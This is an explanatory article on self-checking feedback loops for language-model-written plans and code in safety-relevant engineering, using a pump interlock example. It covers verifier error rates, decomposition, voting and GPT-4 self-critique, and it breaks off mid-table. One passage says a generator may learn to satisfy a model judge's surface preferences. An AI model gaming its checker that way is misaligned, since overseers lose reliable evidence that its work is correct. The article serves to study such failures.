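# Self-Checking and Feedback Loops for Plans and Code Written by Language Models in Safety-Relevant Engineering

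## How do self-checking loops work, and what decides whether their output is right?

In a self-checking loop, a language model writes a draft, a check accepts or rejects it, and the model revises after each rejection until a draft passes or the attempts run out. Tools that write software with language models commonly work this way. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full cycle as analysing requirements, writing code, running tests, diagnosing errors and applying fixes. Engineers also apply the cycle to plans, simulation scripts and control programs for factories and power grids, where a wrong program can do physical harm.

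In a hypothetical plant, a pump moves water out of a storage tank. If the pump runs while the tank is empty, its seals overheat, so the plant needs an interlock, which is logic that blocks or stops an action while some condition holds. An engineer asks a language model to write one for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors, runs its program and sets outputs in a repeating scan cycle. The pump must stop when the level falls below 20% and stay off until an operator presses reset. The model's first draft stops the pump, but when a simulated test lowers the level to 15% and then raises it to 25%, the pump restarts without a reset. The model is then given its draft and the test result. It adds a latch that holds the pump off, and the second draft passes.

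The program here is the *artefact*, which is what the model produces and the loop checks. An artefact can also be a plan or a script. The *generator* is the model call that writes or rewrites the artefact, and the *checker* is whatever judges it, here a simulated test. The engineer's request is the *specification*, which states what the artefact must do. A *stopping rule* ends the loop, here at the first draft that passes.

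The finished interlock may still be wrong. If the level sensor sticks at 60%, the program will keep pumping after the tank is empty. The test could not have caught this, because the specification doesn't cover sensor faults. A checker can also make errors, either by passing an incorrect artefact (a *false acceptance*) or by failing a correct one (a *false rejection*).

### What counts as right

An engineering domain is safety-relevant when a fault in the artefact can injure people, damage equipment or cut off a service that people depend on. These domains are difficult for self-checking loops because a fault may stay hidden until it is too late to correct. A web developer can often withdraw a bug the same afternoon, whereas a fault in an interlock may go unnoticed for years, until the tank runs empty and the interlock is needed.

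"Right" also has several meanings, and a plan can be right in one sense but not another. A plan is executable if each step is possible in the state that the earlier steps leave behind. It reaches its goal if the last step leaves the system in the specified state. It is safe if the system never passes through a forbidden state. For example, a plan for emptying the tank might start the pump, wait ten seconds and only then open the outlet valve. Every step is possible and the tank ends up empty, but the plan is unsafe because the pump runs against a closed valve for ten seconds, which is a forbidden state.

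An experiment with text-adventure games shows the gap between the first two standards. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, plan short quests in 50 games, with up to four model calls per game. When the feedback listed the commands that were possible at the point of failure, only 2 of the 50 runs ended on an impossible command, but 15 failed to win.

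Compiling shows that a program follows the rules of its programming language, and passing tests shows that it behaves correctly on the inputs tested. To meet its requirement, the program must behave correctly on every input the plant can produce. Ray and Goyal also gave their loop 15 small programming tasks, each with one visible test and a larger hidden set for the final score. All 15 first drafts passed the visible test, so the loop stopped without reporting any failure to the model, although one of the programs was wrong.

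### The loop, step by step

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes their general form as an input, a model, an evaluation step, an update step, a stopping criterion and a maximum number of rounds. For engineering artefacts, with at most T attempts, the loop runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a draft from the specification.
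2. The checker accepts or rejects the draft, and may return feedback.
3. If the checker accepts, the loop returns the draft and stops.
4. If the checker rejects and attempts remain, the generator writes a new draft, and the loop goes back to step 2.
5. If no attempts remain, the loop returns nothing.

Step 4 does not specify what the generator receives as input. In *self-repair*, it is given its failed draft, with or without feedback, and tries to correct it. In *resampling*, it starts again from the specification, with no information about the failed draft.

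Designers have handled step 5 differently. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early loop, one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it for at most four rounds, with all earlier drafts and comments kept in the prompt. The procedure returns its last draft whatever the final criticism was. That is reasonable for polishing an email, but for an interlock it would mean that the program goes into the controller whether it passed the check or the loop ran out of rounds.

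Two other papers from the same spring used evidence from running code. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one component makes an attempt, a second scores it, and a third turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. For programming tasks, the score came from up to six unit tests that the model had written itself. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) had the model explain its own code line by line and act on error messages and test results. This raised accuracy by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests and by 2–3% on database queries, which had no tests to run.

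The stopping rule in step 3 can account for an entire reported improvement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some early studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated this method with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model decided for itself when to stop, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy to 74.7%. The answer key had kept the model from revising correct answers, but an engineer commissioning a new interlock has no answer key.

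### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction*, also called *self-critique*, for a loop in which the model relies on its own judgement alone. *External feedback*, by contrast, is information from outside the model. The table sorts the common sources.

| Source | What the generator gets back | How a wrong artefact can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | A written critique or a verdict | The misreading behind the error can also hide it |
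| Another model | A written critique or a verdict | Models with similar training can have the same blind spots |
| Compiler | An error message with a line number | A reversed comparison compiles perfectly well |
| Tests | Pass or fail for each case, often with expected and observed values | The fault shows only on inputs outside the tests |
| Simulator | Levels, pressures or voltages over time | The scenario is missing, or the simulated plant differs from the real one |
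| Formal tool | A proof, or a counterexample | Nobody wrote down the property that matters |
| Person | Comments or approval | The reviewer is hurried, or trusts a program that looks tidy |

Self-critique takes the fewest resources of these methods, but it can be very weak. When Madaan and colleagues applied their loop to mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if all its objections were correct, they covered at most 6 of the 25 wrong answers in each hundred, a false-acceptance rate of at least 76%. The model is from 2023, and current ones are far better at mathematics, but the calculation shows that a check that approves nearly everything can miss most errors.

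*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual recommendation that builders use a deterministic check, such as a compiler or a test suite, wherever one exists, and keep model judges for criteria that such checks cannot cover, such as the clarity of documentation. The guide's reason is that persuasive wording cannot change a test's result. A model judge, however, may score the same draft differently on two runs, and over many rounds the generator may learn to satisfy the judge's surface preferences.

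This is sound advice, but a deterministic checker can give the same wrong verdict every time. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers that came with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and discarded 45 tasks because their checkers were defective. In 35 of those, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passed.

Deterministic checks also differ in how much they cover. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that unit tests treat a program as a black box and are less comprehensive than a proof checker, so they can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. How far to trust a checker therefore depends less on its type than on how often that particular checker makes each kind of error.

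### How many accepted artefacts are wrong

Let p be the chance that a draft is right. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the checker passes a draft that is wrong, and b the false-rejection rate, the chance that it fails one that is right. Take 1,000 drafts with p = 0.6, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. Six hundred drafts are right, and the checker passes 540 of them. Four hundred are wrong, and it passes 20 of those. So 560 drafts get through and 20 of them, or 3.6%, are wrong. In symbols:

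share of accepted artefacts that are wrong = (1 − p)a / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

Aksu (2026) states the same result as odds in *Odds Law*. One check multiplies the odds that an artefact is right by (1 − b)/a. In the example, the factor is 18, which raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 27:1. If a checker passes wrong drafts as often as right ones, the factor is 1 and the check leaves the odds unchanged.

The generator matters as much as the checker. If a and b stay the same but the job is harder, so that only one draft in ten is right, the loop accepts 90 right drafts and 45 wrong ones out of every 1,000. A third of the accepted drafts are then wrong. An engineer who knows only that "the tests catch 95% of errors" therefore can't tell how far to trust a program that has passed them.

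False rejections do less damage to the result and mostly add attempts. If drafts are resampled until one passes, the expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance that a draft passes, which here is 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove this retry law in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. It follows that if every draft has the same chance of being right, extra attempts don't change the share of accepted artefacts that are wrong. Each attempt is a fresh draw from the same mixture, so 3.6% of what passes is wrong regardless of how many attempts it took.

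All this assumes that the attempts are independent of one another and that the checker has the same a for every wrong draft and the same b for every right one. For a single attempt, the formula still holds when a and b vary between drafts, provided it uses their averages over this generator's own drafts. It becomes unreliable when somebody measures a on one set of errors, such as bugs planted by hand, and applies it to a model that makes different ones.

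Stacking several checks on the same draft makes the assumption of independence even less accurate, since drafts that fool one check tend to fool the next. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) models a case where half the drafts are right and each check catches 70% of errors on average, but the misses cluster on particular drafts. After five checks, assuming independence gives about 2 wrong drafts per 1,000 accepted, while the model with clustered misses gives 47.

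### Why more attempts can make the result less trustworthy

Tasks also differ from one another, and this is enough to break the reassuring result about retries. Suppose that p = 0.6, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10 hold on 90% of tasks, and that the model never solves the remaining 10%. Perhaps these need a fact about the plant that is missing from the prompt. The loop resamples until a draft passes or it reaches its limit. Out of 1,000 tasks the outcome is this:

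| Limit on attempts | Tasks with an accepted artefact | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 509 | 23 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 838 | 44 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 940 | 72 | 7.7% |
| None | 1,000 | 132 | 13.2% |

The first row follows from the formula. On the 900 solvable tasks, the checker passes 486 right drafts and 18 wrong ones. On the 100 unsolvable tasks, every draft is wrong, and it passes 5. With ten attempts, nearly all the solvable tasks end in an accepted artefact, and 3.6% of these are wrong, as before. The unsolvable tasks cause the increase. Each attempt at one has a 95% chance of being correctly rejected, so the chance that all ten are rejected is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the checker accepts a wrong artefact before the budget runs out. With no limit on attempts, it eventually accepts one for every unsolvable task.

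Easy tasks leave the loop early, so the tasks that remain are increasingly ones the model cannot solve. By the tenth attempt, these make up 99% of the tasks still in the loop. The longer loop raises the number of accepted artefacts from 509 to 940 and the number of right ones from 486 to 868, but a larger share of the accepted artefacts is wrong. An operator who sees only the number accepted would miss this. The number of attempts an artefact took is the only available sign of whether it is right, and it is worth recording because 28% of the artefacts that passed between the fourth attempt and the tenth are wrong.

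How long the loop should run depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. In this example, the seventh attempt adds slightly more wrong artefacts than right ones. If one wrong artefact does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after three attempts. If it does more than about 21 times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, and the plant would be better off without the loop unless a stronger check follows it. A factor of 21 is not extreme for an interlock that protects people.

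Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code, and the example above follows their model of easy and hard tasks. They drew 200 programs for each task from several models of the time, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard unit tests, and then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on them. False acceptances became more frequent as the number of attempts rose. The models solved many tasks almost always and others almost never. When the researchers treated the harm of a false acceptance as four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. The rise in false acceptances was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

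The successors to the models in that study solve far more tasks on the first attempt. A higher p helps, as the formula shows, but it does not make all tasks equally easy. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic steps and found that error rates varied so sharply along the chain that a single pooled rate did not describe the data.

### What the error rates look like in practice

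The example's false acceptance rate (a = 0.05) is close to what a strong current model achieves when it writes the checks itself, but its false rejection rate (b = 0.10) is far too low. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked them to write a checker for each task, a program that should accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. The tasks covered calls to software tools, changes to the state of a simulated environment and repairs to code. GPT-6 Astra ranked first when all the models ran in the same agent software. Its checkers accepted 5.4% of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.6% of the correct ones. For those rates and p = 0.6, the formula gives 5.1% as the share of accepted artefacts that are wrong. Across all 19 models, false acceptance ranged from 3.7% to 20.8% and false rejection from 29.8% to 78.9%.

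These errors are spread very unevenly across checkers. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. One such checker's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless look-up, so it failed all nine valid solutions that used it. Retrying against such a checker is useless however good the drafts are, and an average b of 0.33 does not show this. In a safety-relevant loop, this failure is at least more benign than accepting a wrong solution, because the loop returns nothing and an engineer has a reason to investigate.

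A self-checking loop gives no signal when it accepts a wrong program. Shinn and colleagues tested such a loop with GPT-4 on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The model's first-attempt accuracy was about 80% on both. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the loop raised accuracy to 91%. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell to 77%. The generator and loop design were the same, but the model's tests for MBPP let through far more wrong programs, and the loop stopped whenever one passed.

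### What a sound verifier changes

A *sound verifier* is a checker that never accepts an artefact that violates the stated specification. For such a checker a = 0, and the formula gives zero for every p above zero and any number of attempts, so extra attempts take more computing time but add no wrong artefacts. In the mixed example, ten attempts would yield an accepted artefact on nearly all of the 900 solvable tasks and on none of the 100 unsolvable ones, which a person would have to take over. Stroebl and colleagues give the proof checker as their standard case, and they note that its false rejections matter much less because the loop can try again.

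That guarantee covers only the specification. Among artefacts that meet the specification, let u be the share that still fail the real requirement. A sound verifier has no grounds for rejecting these, so if it accepts them at the same rate as the others, a share u of everything it accepts will be wrong in the plant. More attempts or a more rigorous proof will not reduce u, and there is no reason to expect u to be small, because a gap in the specification affects every draft written from it. For example, the request for the pump interlock did not mention a stuck level sensor, so the loop could return a hundred different interlocks, each with a valid proof that it meets the request, and all of them could let the pump run dry when the sensor sticks.

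## Does breaking a task into steps make plans and code more valid?

A checker can only accept what the generator produces. Breaking the task into steps, or *decomposition*, is a common way to improve the generator's drafts. The term covers three techniques. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. It can write a plan or pseudocode and then write the program from it. Or a system can split the work into subtasks, give each one to a separate model call and check each result before moving on.

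For the pump interlock, a model that writes out its reasoning would work through what happens at a level of 15% before writing any code. A model that plans would first list the trip, the latch and the reset. A system that splits the work would write and test the trip logic before starting on the reset. Reasoning and planning by themselves only give the model more of its own text to work from, and that text may be wrong.

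### Reasoning aloud

Asking a model to "think step by step" is called chain-of-thought prompting. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers on it and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found strong gains mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains elsewhere.

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model complete much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and add them to a running total. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four such steps when answering directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100.

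Current reasoning models write out such steps without being asked, so the instruction adds little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that it gave reasoning models only marginal gains and made them take 20–80% longer. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, saw the same pattern on school mathematics. The instruction raised the score of the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B from 67.3% to 81.4%, but that of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematical reasoning, only from 83.8% to 86.1%. Showing Mathstral worked examples written by people, long the standard method, lowered its score to 74.2% at best. The researchers suggest that the examples also impose a style and a format, which distract the model from the problem. These are small models from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence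 of the size of the effect in today's systems.

### Writing the plan first

Writing a plan before the code helps if the model writing the plan is good at the problem. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a numbered plan and the same or another model write the program from it. The table shows the percentage of 175 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that each model solved.

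| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |

Eight of the 14 models that coded from their own plans did worse than they did without a plan. Plans from a weaker model can also make a stronger coder perform worse. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3% of problems alone and 50.9% when it followed plans by its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from bringing in a better problem-solver, and little from planning itself. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning to isolate the effect of the plan, so the results don't show what a plan adds when a model has already reasoned at length.

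Plans are more useful when they draw on evidence from earlier attempts. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly rewrites programs for graphics processors. Adding a separate planning step raised the share of programs that ran only when the plan used feedback from earlier attempts, and it helped models weak at reasoning the most. Randomised feedback made every model perform worse.

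### Debugging the strategy before the code

A program that faithfully follows a wrong plan will also be wrong, so it makes sense to test the plan first. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*. In *generalized planning*, the goal is one program that solves every task in a family, such as delivering any number of packages with any number of trucks. They defined the tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for actions, their preconditions and effects, and goals.

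Pseudocode can't be executed, so a model tested it by following it to write plans for six small tasks. VAL, a program that checks plans against a PDDL definition, then identified any action whose preconditions did not hold. The model used VAL's report to find and rewrite the faulty part of its pseudocode, for up to five rounds. Only the best version went on to the coding stage. In one delivery domain, the first version loaded a package onto a plane while the package was still inside a truck. VAL rejected the loading action, and the model added a step to unload the truck first.

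With DeepSeek-V3.2, the finished programs solved an average of 82% of tasks across 17 domains, against 68% for a reimplementation of an earlier method that sent its strategy straight to coding. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, with these average success rates:

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60% | 48% | 64% |
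| No debugging of the strategy | 49% | 50% | 59% |
| No diagnosis before repairing code | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| One initial program instead of up to three | 40% | 45% | 65% |

Debugging the strategy raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points and Qwen's by 5, while Llama did slightly better without it. For GPT-4o, restarting with a fresh program helped more than any other part, so some of the improvement comes simply from more attempts. The strategy test is also imperfect, because a model can make a mistake while following a correct strategy and then "repair" pseudocode that was already correct.

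### Handing the search to a planner

A conventional planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to the goal, solved 95% of the same tasks within 45 seconds each. It needs a PDDL description, which an expert normally has to write, but a language model can write it instead.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a pipeline on this division of labour. One model call turns a plain-language request into a structured summary and then into PDDL. A planner searches for a plan, and a validator reports errors in the PDDL. A coordinating model reads these logs and chooses a specialised agent (another model call with its own instructions) to repair the syntax, the timing or a missing constraint. After at most four rounds, a last call translates the plan back into plain language. The table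 shows average success rates on four task families from PlanBench, a benchmark of long-horizon planning.

| Model | Plain model | With the PDDL pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing because it already solved nearly every task on its own. Plain GPT-5.4 scored far below the smaller and older GPT-5-mini, so part of its 70-point gain may reflect an unusually weak baseline. The grading also adds some noise. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer, and when the researchers regraded the same plans, success rates on individual tasks moved by up to 12 points.

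The pipeline can also make results worse. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. On scheduling problems, which are hard because many constraints must be satisfied at once, it made little difference to GPT-5.4. If a model can already solve a problem directly, translating the problem into PDDL adds another chance to make a mistake.

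Feedback accounts for much of the performance of such systems. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a similar pipeline. Removing the agent that comments on finished plans cut the rate of the best outcomes by 20.8 percentage points. Without its feedback tools, the system wrote invalid PDDL for 11% of problems.

The PDDL now serves as the specification, so the planner guarantees only that a plan satisfies the PDDL. If the model leaves out the rule against pumping into a closed valve, the validator will accept a plan that breaks that rule.

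### How errors compound

When a model carries out a long task without a planner, small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance that all n steps succeed is p to the power n. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%. The chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

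This assumes p stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it can fall as the task goes on. In their adding task, the models were given the numbers and the plan, so only the execution could go wrong. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, answering without reasoning, had a less than 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

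To find out why, the researchers rewrote a model's earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models handled a long history of correct answers better, but not a history full of mistakes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to verify their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

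A loop that keeps every failed draft in the prompt could therefore make the next draft worse, at least with a model that doesn't reason before answering. Making a fresh call for each step, with only the current state in the prompt, avoids this if the state is correct.

### What a check on every step buys

One way to check a step is to ask several times and compare the answers. Suppose that a step has one right answer, which each call gives with probability p, and one wrong answer. The system keeps asking until one answer leads by k votes. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The two differ only in that k right votes have become wrong ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The chance of choosing the wrong answer is therefore:

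error per step = 1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^k]

With p = 0.99, a few extra votes make an enormous difference:

| Required lead k | Average votes per step | Error per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

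The last column is the number of moves needed to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. An answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because rambling answers were wrong far more often.

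The model's error rate per step was closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. At that rate, with a lead of three, the formula predicts about one wrong decision in a billion and a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle, so the error-free run was the expected result.

Voting is practical only when each vote covers a small step. If p is 0.99, then by the researchers' formula, voting on blocks of 100 moves takes 2.7 times as much computation as voting on single moves with the same lead. Voting on blocks of 1,000 moves takes about 23,000 times as much, because two long answers almost never agree in full. This may be why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority voting when one answer covered many steps.

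### When votes agree on the wrong answer

The formula also requires each call to be right more than half the time. If p is 0.4, waiting for a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a right decision from 40% to 23%.

Errors must also be independent, and in the puzzle they were not entirely independent. One step took 18 votes, which would be almost impossible if every vote had a 1-in-1,000 chance of error. In two of the wrong answers at that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, but the researchers could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

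Aksu calculates that if such shared errors give votes a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to no more than about ten independent ones. If the shared cause makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong decision more certain. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a different model of correlation and also derives a minimum error rate that adding agents cannot remove.

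### Why engineering tasks rarely split so neatly

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step. A short list of disks contains all the information the next call needs. Each position has exactly one correct next move, so the system can count votes by exact match. Interlock code has none of these advantages. Two correct programs may share no lines, and no one has decided in advance where one step ends and the next begins.

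Some engineering tasks can be split into independent pieces. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model, to translate descriptions of block-stacking problems into PDDL. With 100 blocks, it got 30% right when it translated the whole description at once, and 100% when it translated one sentence at a time. No line of the output depended on any other, so the researchers could just join the lines.

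They also found a case where fewer steps work better. A sentence such as "there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are in one stack" expands into thousands of lines of PDDL. In nearly every domain, the model was more accurate when it wrote a short Python program to generate those lines than when it wrote them out directly. When a task repeats by rule, an ordinary program can do the repetition without making errors at individual steps, and only the program needs checking.

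Control logic is harder to divide because its parts share outputs and timing. Suppose one model call writes the trip that stops the pump when the tank level is low, and another writes the manual start. Each passes its own test. On many PLCs, if two parts of a program set the same output during one scan, the later one takes effect. If the start logic comes second, an operator who holds down the start button can run the pump in an empty tank. Neither subtask contains the fault, so checking each one more carefully won't find it. A test of the assembled program might, but there are many interactions to cover, since ten subtasks form 45 pairs that could interfere.

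*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents in long tasks whose individual actions look reasonable but rest on unverified assumptions about the state of the system, such as which directory they are working in. When an assumption is false, later steps build on it and the agent drifts away from its goal. In a plant, a procedure might similarly assume that a valve is still open because an earlier step opened it. The remedy is to read the valve's actual position before the step that depends on it.

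A bad split can also leave work out. If the plan for the interlock lists the trip and the reset but omits the response to a power failure, no call will write that logic and no subtask check will test for it. Splitting the work also doesn't help with the stuck level sensor, because every call and every vote starts from the same incomplete request. Someone who knows the plant has to add the missing requirement before the model divides the work.

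## Can a language model find the errors in its own plans?

Even when a model divides a task well, it can write a plan with a wrong step, and the easiest way to check the plan is to use the same model. Planning is a good test of this self-checking because a short program can determine exactly whether a plan obeys its stated rules, which lets researchers count how often the result of the model's own check is wrong.

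### How a program checks a plan

Most of this research uses Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. Its PDDL description has four actions. Two of them pick a block up from the table and put it down there, and the other two take a block off another block and stack it on one. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Picking up a block looks like this, where a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it:

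```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model proposes six actions. The checking program keeps a list of facts currently true. For each action, it checks the preconditions against the list, then deletes the facts the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true.

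| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take C off A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty: all true | Holding C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | Holding C: true | C is on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, hand is empty: all true | Holding A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | B is clear, holding A: both true | A is on B; B is no longer clear; hand is empty |
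| 5 | Pick up B | B is clear: **false** | Plan rejected |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached | |

The actions in this plan are in the wrong order, and moving steps 3 and 4 to the end fixes it. The plan looks sensible at a glance because every action serves some part of the goal. If all six actions had passed, the program would also have tested whether the final list of facts contains the goal.

If S is the set of true facts, an action that passes its test leads to the state (S without the facts it deletes) ∪ (the facts it adds). The work of checking a plan this way grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. Finding a plan is much harder, and no known method for the general problem is fast in every case.

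### What VAL guarantees

The standard program for checking plans is VAL, which Stein and colleagues used to debug pseudocode. VAL reports the first action that fails, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes. It can also check timed plans, in which an action has a duration and some condition must hold throughout. For example, it could check that an outlet valve stays open for as long as the pump runs.

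If VAL has no bugs, it is a sound verifier for whatever the PDDL states, but the PDDL may be wrong. The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, most PDDL written by language models was grammatical, but only 24.8–34.2% had the right meaning. Planetarium dates from 2024, and newer pipelines do far better.

Bugs in VAL itself are a smaller worry. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that a validator should be simple enough for people to inspect, whereas VAL implements complicated rules in C++. Parts of PDDL are also ambiguous. They wrote another validator for timed plans and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that its checking algorithm follows their definition of a valid plan. The proof does not cover the part that reads the input file. On plans for competition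 problems from 2014, the new validator always agreed with VAL and never took more than a second. This is good evidence that VAL is correct, but only for the PDDL features those problems used.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used GPT-4 instead of VAL to check plans. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems described in English, then judged the plan in a separate call and explained any fault. The loop ran until GPT-4 accepted a plan or had used 15 rounds, and VAL then checked the final plan.

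GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 with self-critique, and 88 with VAL as the critic. The researchers note that the rise from 40 to 55 might come simply from more attempts.

Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid. GPT-4 accepted 54 of those, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, so 41% of the 92 plans it approved would have failed.

The false-acceptance rate of 38 in 45, or 84%, overstates how often GPT-4 accepts invalid plans, because it counts only the plans left at the end of each loop. If GPT-4 rejected an invalid plan and then wrote another, the rate left out the correct rejection. In a later study from the same group, GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans and accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 18.6%. Even at that lower rate, GPT-4 would reject 15 independent invalid plans in a row only about 5% of the time, so most loops on problems it can't solve would still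 end in a false acceptance.

### Judging, explaining and using the explanation

In that later study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) pointed out that self-critique requires a model to judge whether an answer is right, explain what is wrong with it, and use the explanation in its next attempt. To separate these skills, they replaced GPT-4's verdict with that of a sound verifier, then reduced the feedback to "wrong, try again", and finally removed the feedback altogether, so that the model made fresh guesses until the verifier accepted one.

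The study used 100 problems from each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The other two domains are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names, so that a block "craves" the block it sits on. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

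| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
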